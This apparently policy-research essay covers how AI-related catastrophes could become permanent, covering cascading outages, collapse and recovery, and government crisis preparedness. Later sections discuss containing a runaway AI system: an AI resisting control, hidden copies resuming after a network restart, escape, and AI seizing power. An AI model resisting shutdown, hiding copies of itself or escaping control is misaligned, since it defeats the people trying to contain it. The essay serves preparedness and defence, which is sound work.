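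In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count a loss as permanent in three cases: everyone dies, the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, or people live on with no realistic way to regain influence over their future. A recovered society doesn't have to resemble the old one. A society that hasn't recovered by a certain date may still recover later, so anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain what would block recovery.

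### Multiplying likelihood by permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki separate how likely a catastrophe is from how likely it is to be permanent:

chance of a permanent loss through a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × chance of no recovery if it happens

Suppose, using invented figures, that a severe cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of happening and that, if it happens, there is a 0.01 percent chance of no recovery. It then adds 0.002 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss. If a war between nuclear powers has a 1 percent chance of happening and a 1 percent chance of no recovery once it does, it adds 0.01 percentage points, five times as much. An official responsible for keeping services running would still work mainly on the cyberattack, while someone concerned with later generations would work mainly on the war.

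The chance of never recovering from a catastrophe, once it has happened, can rise without anyone becoming less safe. If better backups prevented the milder half of cyberattacks, the chance of an attack would fall from 20 to 10 percent, while the chance of not recovering from one would rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent. The overall chance of an attack with no recovery would stay at 0.002 percent.

People could also lose control permanently without any catastrophe, by gradually handing over decisions to AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for this, but they don't estimate any of the probabilities.

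### How one failure delays the repair of another

In a cascade, one system's breakdown causes others to fail. Puerto Rico had a long cascade after Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to almost the whole island of more than 3 million people on September 20, 2017. Crews took about 11 months to reconnect nearly everyone. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). By the end of December, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without running water and 41 without mobile phone coverage.

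Taps ran dry because the pumps had no power. About 95 percent of mobile phone sites stopped working, so shipping companies couldn't reach many of their drivers, and thousands of containers of supplies sat at the port of San Juan. Hospitals needed trucks to bring diesel for their generators. Within a week of the storm, the US Defense Department reported that only 11 of the island's 69 hospitals had power or fuel. Card payments failed, so people needed cash for food and fuel while many banks and cash machines were out of service. The crews repairing the power lines also needed phones, fuel, food and water, so each shortage could delay the return of electricity.

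Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the disaster caused 2,975 excess deaths in about six months. In the household survey, people attributed roughly a third of the deaths they reported to delayed or interrupted medical care. The hurricane also knocked down antennas and blocked roads, so the power failure didn't cause all of this harm.

A simple calculation shows how much two failures can prolong each other. Suppose crews could restore power in 20 days if the phones worked, and phones in 10 days if the power worked. Each day without phones adds half a day to the power repairs, and each day without power adds 0.8 of a day to the phone repairs. If P is the total number of days without power and C the number without phones,

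P = 20 + 0.5C and C = 10 + 0.8P

Solving these equations gives about 42 days without power and 43 without phones. If phone masts had enough backup fuel that each day without power added only 0.2 of a day to the phone outage, power would return after about 28 days and phones after 16. But if each day of one outage added a full day to the other, the equations would have no solution, because the outages would keep extending each other indefinitely.

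In practice, people improvise, or outsiders break the deadlock. Puerto Rico received crews, generators and cash from the mainland. A cascade could therefore become permanent only if it damaged most of the world at once or something kept helpers away. Few hazards could do that. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a United Nations briefing (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), identified only 10 of 302 known hazards that could escalate globally. They include deadly pandemics, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices, and international war. The briefing treats AI separately, as something that could create or worsen other hazards.

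### Several shocks at once

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause several harms that make one another worse until they destroy humanity's long-term potential. These harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and inequality. Together they could weaken society's ability to deal with any of them. Unemployment might cause unrest, repeated emergencies might exhaust staff and money, and disinformation might prevent people from agreeing on what to do. Rich people who could buy protection would have less reason to help.

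Real disasters support part of this argument. When Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, the US disaster agency had already sent out most of the supplies in its warehouse there because Irma had struck the region two weeks earlier. But shocks don't always combine so badly. In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service. Staff took about four months to restore nearly all of them, but vaccinations continued. One response can also reduce two harms, as when measures against COVID-19 almost eliminated seasonal influenza for a year.

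Bales deliberately leaves out such helpful interactions, so the argument can't show that the harmful ones would outweigh them. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate.

Sienicki and Sienicki are more careful about how harms combine. Shocks can coincide because one causes another or because they share a cause, such as a flaw in software that many services use. Suppose a cyberattack and an epidemic each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year. Either would cost $100 billion by itself, but together they would cost $500 billion because the same officials would have to handle both. Studying them separately would give an expected yearly loss of $20 billion. If the two are independent, the correct figure is $23 billion. If a shared cause raises the chance of both happening in the same year to 5 percent, the figure is $35 billion, even though each shock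 still has a 10 percent chance.

This is a good reason to expect larger losses, but not permanent ones. Bales describes three ways the harm might last. A small group could gain extreme power, competition could push people to hand most decisions to AI systems, or AI systems could seize power from a weakened society. Bales calls all three speculative and is writing about the coming decades. Bales also called AI's hacking skills "rudimentary" in February 2025, but they no longer are, and cyberattacks could multiply within five years. Inequality and distrust usually take longer to weaken a state.

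### A war begun over a misread event

A government could turn a recoverable disaster into a much worse one by blaming the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators soon found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

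American leaders acted on a mistaken report in August 1964, when two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised wider military action. Officials had already been considering escalation, so the mistake didn't cause the Vietnam War by itself. A false accusation is probably most dangerous when leaders are already close to fighting.

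Leaders can also wait for evidence before responding. When a missile killed two people in Poland on November 15, 2022, early reports said it was Russian. Poland and NATO checked the evidence and concluded by the next day that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

A permanent loss would require several unlikely steps. Suppose a disastrous cyberattack has a 10 percent chance of leading a nuclear-armed government to blame the wrong country, that mistake has a 5 percent chance of leading to war, and the war has a 2 percent chance of doing damage from which humanity never recovers. Multiplying these gives a 0.01 percent chance that the cyberattack leads to permanent loss. If AI made evidence so easy to forge that the government was three times as likely to blame the wrong country, that chance would rise to 0.03 percent. It would rise further if automated forces left leaders less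 time to check who was responsible.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend preserving time for verification, which would make war less likely even after a wrong accusation. They don't show that AI has already made wars over wrong accusations more likely, and no publicly known war has begun because a government misidentified a cyberattacker.

### Emergency powers and dependence that outlive the crisis

Governments often take extra powers in an emergency and keep some of them. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, at first for 12 days, but Parliament repeatedly extended it to almost two years. When it ended, a new law made versions of several emergency powers permanent. French voters could still elect a new government to repeal that law, so they had not permanently lost control.

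Germany in 1933 is a much more serious case. The day after a fire in the parliament building, the government suspended civil liberties by an emergency decree that remained in force until foreign armies defeated the regime in 1945. As in Puerto Rico, outsiders ended a situation that people inside could not, but a global dictatorship would have no outsiders to defeat it.

AI could also make such a regime harder to overthrow from within. Dictators have needed soldiers and officials who obey. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986 after much of the army turned against him. Bales suggests that autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could give autocrats unprecedented power. If machines could replace most soldiers and police, a ruler would have less to fear from a mutiny. But the ruler would still need people to maintain the machines, and rival countries would have machines of their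 own.

Dependence on AI could last even without a dictator. Suppose that after a cyberattack, a government with too few engineers hands control of its power grid to an AI system. Twenty years later, most of the engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired. The government can still legally switch the system off, but doing so would cause a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish formal authority from effective influence. They don't treat dependence by itself as permanent, since people may be able to train new engineers or change suppliers. It would become permanent only if people lost every realistic way to reverse it.

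Neither process is likely to finish within five years, but a near-term crisis could start one, especially if the emergency law had no end date or the contract could not be ended.

### How many people would have to survive

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined the worst outcome, in which a collapse of civilisation leads fairly directly to human extinction. Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as food, water, power and government, for more than six months.

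| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
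| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

Survivors could live for a time on food and goods left behind. Rodriguez calls this period the grace period and expects it to last one to ten years after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity. People could use it to learn to farm, and the world already has 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers. But stored food would not save everyone. European explorers who lost their supplies often starved in places where local people lived well, because they didn't know how to find food there.

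Survivors would also be scattered, so a local drought would not kill them all. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000.

Rodriguez warns that this result assumes each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were also a 5 percent chance that a single cause, such as worldwide crop failure, killed every group, the chance of extinction would be just over 5 percent, about 150 times higher. A hostile AI system that searched for survivors would be another shared cause, so the calculation doesn't apply to the "impossible" class of loss of control.

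### Whether survivors would rebuild

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the 14th century. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting damage to the continent's technology or economy, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's work. The survivors kept their tools, fields and skills, and modern survivors would also have books, machines and scrap metal.

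In a separate draft, Rodriguez put the odds of regaining today's technology between 97 and 99.99 percent. That range reflects only the risk that a natural disaster would wipe people out before they finished rebuilding, not the risk that they run out of fuel or keep fighting. Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts were probably wrong. By then Rodriguez had become less optimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

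Jehn (2024) is more cautious in *How long until recovery after collapse*, estimating that people starting again as hunter-gatherers would need about 5,000 years to rebuild an industrial society under favourable conditions. Jehn expects survivors to return to a pre-industrial level if the Earth remains habitable, because early societies grew complex independently in several parts of the world. A return to industry is much less certain, because industrialisation has happened independently only once and earlier generations have used up much of the easily reached coal and metal.

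A catastrophe would be far easier to recover from if it left even one industrial region working, because other regions could adopt its technology. Jehn estimates that industrialisation typically took about 500 years, including the build-up. China cut farming's share of its workforce from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years, because it could adopt technology from countries that had already industrialised.

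Written knowledge is a partial substitute. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) argues that stores of knowledge and seeds, such as the Svalbard vault with its more than a million seed samples, could help people rebuild more of what they lost. But survivors would have to find these stores and work out how to use them. *Population After a Catastrophe* similarly notes that someone with a description of a hydroelectric plant may still be unable to run one.

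The population might not recover even if industry did. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models to question the assumption that it would. Alexandrie explains why in a summary of a 2025 version. If a disaster destroys half of everything, including people, factories and natural resources, each survivor has as much as before and no new economic reason to have more children. The population could then stay at half its old size. If a disaster kills people but leaves everything else intact, the model in which people multiply until resources run short is the only one of the three that clearly predicts a full recovery.

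A smaller population could still have a good future, but Spears and Geruso argue in *With a Whimper* (2023) that it would be more vulnerable to the next threat. Low birth rates may shrink the population even without a catastrophe.

Survivors might also rebuild under a much worse political system. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse, considers this risk more important than whether they rebuild at all. Belfield thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't rule it out. Further wars over food and land could destroy what remained and favour brutal governments.

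### What could improve the estimates

Nobody has observed the collapse of a global industrial civilisation, so any estimate of the chance of no recovery is mostly judgement. Past regional collapses can't support very low estimates. Even if 20 independent societies had collapsed and all had recovered, the chance of no recovery could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a chance above 0.01 percent at the same confidence would take about 30,000 recoveries without a failure. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to study a collapse that killed everyone.

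Researchers could learn more by estimating the steps separately. Utilities could hold exercises in which power and phones fail together and measure how much each failure delays repair of the other. Historians could record how often governments first blamed the wrong country for an attack, how long they took to correct the mistake, and what share of emergency laws ended on schedule. Forecasters could replace "permanent" with a checkable condition, such as electricity supply remaining below half its level before the shock after 20 years.

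Researchers could test the optimistic assumption about surviving knowledge by giving untrained groups manuals and scrap parts and measuring how many can build a working generator or make fertiliser. Volunteers would be healthier and safer than survivors of a real collapse, so a high failure rate would be more informative than a high success rate.

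## What governments and companies should prepare

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking disasters in a risk register, based on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and starting with the worst. Critics prefer capability-based planning, which means identifying abilities that would help in many different disasters, such as the power to order a computer network offline, and building the ones a government lacks. The choice matters for AI because a risk register depends on probability estimates, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI disasters are.

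### Ranking risks or listing abilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Britain as its main example of what risk registers miss. According to the paper, the assessment behind the British register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in a year. The published 2023 register looked two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards. Officials also class AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

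The two-year horizon probably excludes more than the probability floor does. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 0.3 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is about 0.07 percent a year, roughly 70 times the floor. But some preparations take longer than two years. A large transformer can take up to four years to arrive, so if officials order spares only when an attack on the grid seems two years away, the spares could arrive too late.

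The usual lesson about risk registers comes from pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. Britain had stockpiled influenza drugs, which were useless against a coronavirus, and masks and gowns, which were useful but far too few. It had correctly ranked a pandemic near the top but made the mistake of preparing mainly for one kind. This is a good argument for buying supplies that work against many diseases, but a weaker one for no longer ranking risks.

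Planners who avoid probabilities also have trouble choosing what to buy when they can't buy everything. Suppose one ability would help in 20 of 28 imagined crises and another in five of the other eight. If each of those five is ten times as likely as each of the 20, the second ability is 2.5 times as likely to be needed. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately don't weight scenarios by likelihood, and they acknowledge that an ability's priority then depends on which scenarios are chosen. American planners had this problem in the 2000s, when 12 of the 15 scenarios behind their national list of capabilities involved terrorism.

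A government can both rank risks and test its ability to respond to them. Britain already does the two separately, and in 2026 officials assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. However, Mengesha and colleagues found no British body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

### The pilot of August 2026

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-aided biological attacks and AI-aided cyberattacks. They had no class for military crises. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Eight scenarios in each class would make 32, but they give the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

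They listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action on a target, such as cutting off a model that customers are already using. For each scenario, raters judged whether each capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored how much it would help and how much harm it would do.

Existing institutions seemed much better prepared for cyberattacks and biological attacks than for concentration of power or loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 36 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological attacks, 57 percent for concentration of power and 62 percent for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable.

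If a response needs every one of 12 capabilities, partial preparation achieves little. If a government has a 90 percent chance of having each one ready, and the chances are independent, it will have all 12 ready only 28 percent of the time. If the response needed just three, the government would be ready 73 percent of the time. A government that had 11 of the 12 but lacked the last would fail every time, if the raters were right that nothing could replace the missing one.

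Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of outside experts. There is no evidence that the 13 are typical of the other 52. To keep the ratings consistent, raters had to assume that a government lacked the capabilities needed earlier in a response and had the ones needed later, which doesn't describe any real government. The researchers call the numbers illustrative.

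The team compared several rules for choosing capabilities, such as preferring those that do little harm or those that have no substitute. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis by themselves, which ranked cutting off a deployed model first. A government could therefore choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which costs little, before settling the argument about probabilities.

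### Cyberattacks and outbreaks

The most useful preparations for a cyberattack are offline backups, manual controls and spare equipment. In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army officer, recommends that civilian industries copy the military habit of having four ways to do anything essential: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. He thinks Colonial Pipeline may have planned too little for shutting down and restarting by hand.

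Four systems are much safer than one only if they don't share a weakness. If each fails in 10 percent of attacks and the failures are independent, all four fail in one attack in 10,000. If the first three fail only because they all need the internet, which goes down in 10 percent of attacks, all four fail in about one attack in 100. An operator should therefore test the fourth system with the network disconnected.

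A backup can be as simple as a phone line. After an intrusion in November, a US Treasury bureau disconnected some systems, extended its filing deadlines, and told banks to phone a hotline with urgent reports of suspicious activity for the police (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). The hotline could handle the most urgent reports, though not the bureau's normal traffic.

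Spares are expensive, and their value depends on how long a replacement takes. In the earlier example, a region with only five spare transformers waited two years for the other 10 it needed. With 15 spares, it would have regained full capacity in a month. Neighbouring utilities could split the cost of a shared pool if their equipment is compatible, but Franco warns that AI could let an attacker strike many regions at once, so the neighbours might all need the same spares. The same risk is an argument for keeping local stocks of food, fuel and medicine.

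The first priority for an outbreak is early detection, since a three-week delay can multiply deaths by eight if infections double weekly. Vaccines would take longer, even under the ambitious target set by CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development. It wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, but infections that doubled weekly would multiply about 20,000-fold in that time.

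Protective equipment can slow the disease in the meantime if a country has enough of it on the first day. A country with a million essential workers, including nurses, water engineers and lorry drivers, would need 100 million disposable respirators for 100 days if each worker used one a day. It would need only a million reusable respirators, plus replacement filters. Reusable respirators last for years in storage and work against diseases nobody has yet identified, so stockpiling them avoids the mistake in the influenza plan.

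Screening orders for synthetic DNA can prevent a biological attack. Forecasters expected that screening, combined with better-protected AI models, would remove much of the risk that AI adds. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so a law in one country helps less than a rule that every supplier follows. Screening also can't stop someone who already has the pathogen, or an outbreak that starts with a laboratory accident.

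### Crises between armed forces

In a military crisis, leaders mostly need time and a way to reach the other side. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends similar private channels for AI emergencies because large international meetings are too slow.

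A crisis hotline helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Governments could make an unanswered call less likely by agreeing in advance who must answer and how quickly, and that answering is not an admission of fault.

Armed forces can also build delays into automated systems. In the earlier example of escalating drone attacks, ten replies took ten minutes. If both sides had to wait ten minutes before each reply, the same exchange would take almost two hours, which might be long enough for officers to discover that a software error had started it. But a force that waits during a real attack could lose people and equipment, so neither side is likely to accept a long delay unless it trusts the other to do the same.

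Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements before they have the political support to sign them. Diplomats had a full draft of an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016, so they could move quickly once opinion changed. A draft on pausing automated weapons in a crisis would be harder to write, because each side would want a way to check that the other had paused.

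### Containing a runaway AI system

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to the two kinds of loss of control. For accidents, the response is circuit-breakers, which automatically disconnect systems when something passes a set limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already use them. If a breaker fails, it should leave systems disconnected, because a runaway process might otherwise continue unnoticed.

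Governments and companies should prepare a staged shutdown in case an AI system resists control. Officials would authorise each step separately and keep it in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone.

| Level | If an AI system is resisting | If agents are malfunctioning | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular machines | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a human must approve | Up to one data centre |
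| 1 | Cutting networks, denying computing power | Emergency orders to switch off AI systems, splitting national networks | A region or a country |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Possibly billions of people |

The lowest level of breaker is cheap enough to build now. If one tripped by mistake once a month and each stoppage cost a data centre $1 million, a large operator could probably accept the loss of $12 million a year. Mistakenly turning off a national power grid even once in ten years would be intolerable, so Gruetzemacher would leave the highest level to people except in extreme circumstances.

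*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. An official who waits for certainty could therefore lose the chance to use less drastic measures.

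Restarting the network could let a hidden copy of the AI resume its work. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing computers back in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer proposes building another AI system to hunt the escaped one. Gruetzemacher notes that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so engineers would have to worry about both systems. Replacing the network equipment and computers would be the most reliable method, but also the slowest.

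### The harm a shutdown would do

Past internet shutdowns give some idea of what containment would cost. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet for five days in January and February 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct loss at $90 million or more. A similar shutdown in 2026 would do much more damage in a country that relies on the internet for payments, deliveries and hospital records.

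Power cuts kill people directly. Anderson and Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that a blackout of about a day in New York City in August 2003 killed about 90 people in a city of 8 million. At the same rate, a one-day blackout across the whole United States would kill about 3,800. That rate may be too high for places with less heat and fewer tall buildings than New York, but a shutdown lasting weeks would kill far more people per day, because generators would run out of fuel and water pumps would stop.

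A shutdown is worth ordering when

chance that the threat is real × chance that the shutdown stops it × deaths it would prevent > deaths the shutdown would cause

Suppose a runaway AI system would kill 100,000 people, and a one-day national blackout would kill 3,800 but have an even chance of stopping the system. The blackout is then worthwhile only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 8 percent. If the system would kill only 5,000 people, the blackout is not worthwhile even when the threat is certain to be real, because it would save an expected 2,500 lives and kill 3,800 people.

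If backup power for hospitals and home medical equipment halved the deaths from a blackout, officials could order a shutdown at about a 4 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 8 percent, and probably sooner. Gruetzemacher considers this a main reason to invest in food supplies, medicines and spare power, and argues that leaders who know the country can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is needed. They might also order one too readily, so less harmful shutdowns would need stricter rules about evidence.

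### Plans in China and the United States

China has gone furthest in listing AI among national emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as things to monitor and prevent. Separate, non-binding guidance from a national standards committee sorts AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

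In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that under them developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

These documents show that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but they don't show that officials could contain a severe incident. Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that mechanisms for preventing catastrophes remain underdeveloped. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still urging the country to swiftly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

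The United States has relied on voluntary cooperation. Under President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before they give other partners access. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, which they can seldom afford on their own.

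The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched in July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising reports, using existing authorities and resources. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

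Security experts disagree about whether Gold Eagle will help. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor argues that private companies already do this work well. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security sees value in a body that removes duplicate reports and sends fixes to everyone affected, but thinks the centre that handles the reports has too few analysts. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers.

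The clearinghouse could slow repairs rather than speed them up if it has too few analysts. Suppose it receives 500 reports a week and its analysts can handle 300. After ten weeks, 2,000 reports would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost seven weeks if analysts took them in order. Attackers would not wait that long. The security firm Mandiant found in March that they were already exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a fix appeared. Moussouris advises the government to accept that one organisation has limited capacity, and to build up that capacity deliberately. Gold Eagle could also reduce the delay by handling only flaws that affect many essential services.

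In September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help most when an AI agent running in one country attacks computers in the other, because a quick explanation might prevent the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel can't help contain the agent unless officials at each end can reach the company or data centre involved.

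### What banks have planned

Banks have more practical plans than most industries, partly because regulators require them. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the largest American banks have worked on how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack. AI companies' "day after" exercises have focused more on the political reaction.

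Many American banks also take part in Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme in which they make encrypted copies of customers' account records every night and keep them off their ordinary networks. If an attack destroyed a bank's systems, another institution could use the copies to give customers access to their money. This is a good model for other industries because it protects the minimum that customers need and doesn't depend on restoring everything.

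Banks need to reassure depositors, who can cause a second crisis even after engineers have solved the first. AI agents might make that second crisis develop faster. Mills notes one economist's suggestion that agents could start a bank run by moving many households' cash to accounts with higher interest. JPMorgan has begun blocking agents from customers' accounts while it looks for safer ways to connect them. But a bank's own plan can't cover a failure of electricity or telecommunications. Mills found it unclear how far the federal government has planned for a crisis that combines disrupted services with a political backlash.

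### Reporting an incident and having the power to stop it

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, with different deadlines. Zhang and colleagues give the main ones.

| Rule | Deadline | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
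| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Five days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |

A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if a 24-hour deadline had started then, officials could have received the report ten days after the attack. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

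Whoever receives the reports also needs the power to act on them. California's emergency services office receives reports under SB 53, but the law doesn't let it order a developer to switch off a model. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but that wouldn't contain an attack already under way. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws are written on the assumption that the recipient can identify the cause, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify who that recipient is.

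The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. In early 2026 Chinese regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. But neither the Commission nor Chinese regulators could recall every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. To deal with those copies, officials would need powers over data centres and networks.

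Chatham House recommends that governments write emergency powers in advance, with conditions that activate them automatically. These powers would let officials demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions. Chatham House also recommends letting judges and the public scrutinise how officials use them. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, so a fixed end date would be a sensible addition.

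A useful exercise would run from the report of a simulated attack until someone had stopped it. Suppose officials took two hours to read the report, ten to decide which agency was responsible, 20 to find a legal basis for acting and four to reach the data centre. Halving the reading time would save one of the 36 hours. Choosing the agency and writing the legal order beforehand could save nearly 30.

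### Prevention or resilience

Governments disagree more about what to fund than about whether to prepare. They can put prevention first by testing models before release, limiting who can use them or slowing their development. Or they can spend more on resilience, including spare equipment, stockpiles, backups and emergency drills.

People who favour prevention point out that some losses, such as deaths, are permanent. They also object that resilience can excuse reckless development. If the public pays for backups and stockpiles, an AI company can release a dangerous model knowing that others will bear much of the cost. The company may even cite those preparations as evidence that the release is safe.

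Insurance economists call this problem moral hazard, and it matters more in some cases than others. Some economists argued in the 1970s that drivers with seat belts would take more risks and cancel out the benefit. Cohen and Einav tested this with American data in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) and found no significant sign of it. Their result is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a reckless driver may die in the crash, while an AI company would suffer only a small part of the damage from a national cyberattack.

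The objection is stronger for some disasters than for others. If resilience cuts the loss from an event by a share r, and more reckless development multiplies the chance of the event by m, the expected loss still falls as long as

m × (1 − r) < 1

If backups cut the loss from a cyberattack by 40 percent, relaxing prevention would have to make an attack about 67 percent more likely to cancel the benefit. If preparations could reduce the harm from a loss of control over AI by only 5 percent, making it just over 5 percent more likely would be enough. Resilience is therefore a poor reason to relax prevention of disasters that people couldn't recover from.

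People who favour resilience reply that it helps whichever forecast is right. A hospital can use the same offline records after an AI-aided attack, an ordinary ransomware attack or a flood. Gruetzemacher adds that resilience is politically easier than a pause in AI development. Voluntary prevention has also proved fragile. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

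That reply is mostly right, but resilience spending still has to justify its cost. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion a year and would cut the loss from a $100 billion cyberattack by 30 percent. If the chance of an attack is one in three each year, as Bridgewater assumes, the programme saves an average of $10 billion a year. If the chance is one in 20, it saves $1.5 billion, less than it costs. To break even, it would have to prevent another $500 million a year in losses from storms, accidents and ordinary crime. That is plausible for backup power, but much less so for equipment that only helps against AI agents.

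Some measures help with both prevention and recovery. A physical switch that lets people shut down a power station can stop an incident from becoming uncontrollable and also help operators restart safely after an ordinary failure. Governments could reduce the moral hazard by charging AI developers for part of the cost of preparation, in proportion to the risk their models add. They would need a way to measure that risk, and developers would have a reason to understate it, so independent testers would have to do the measuring.
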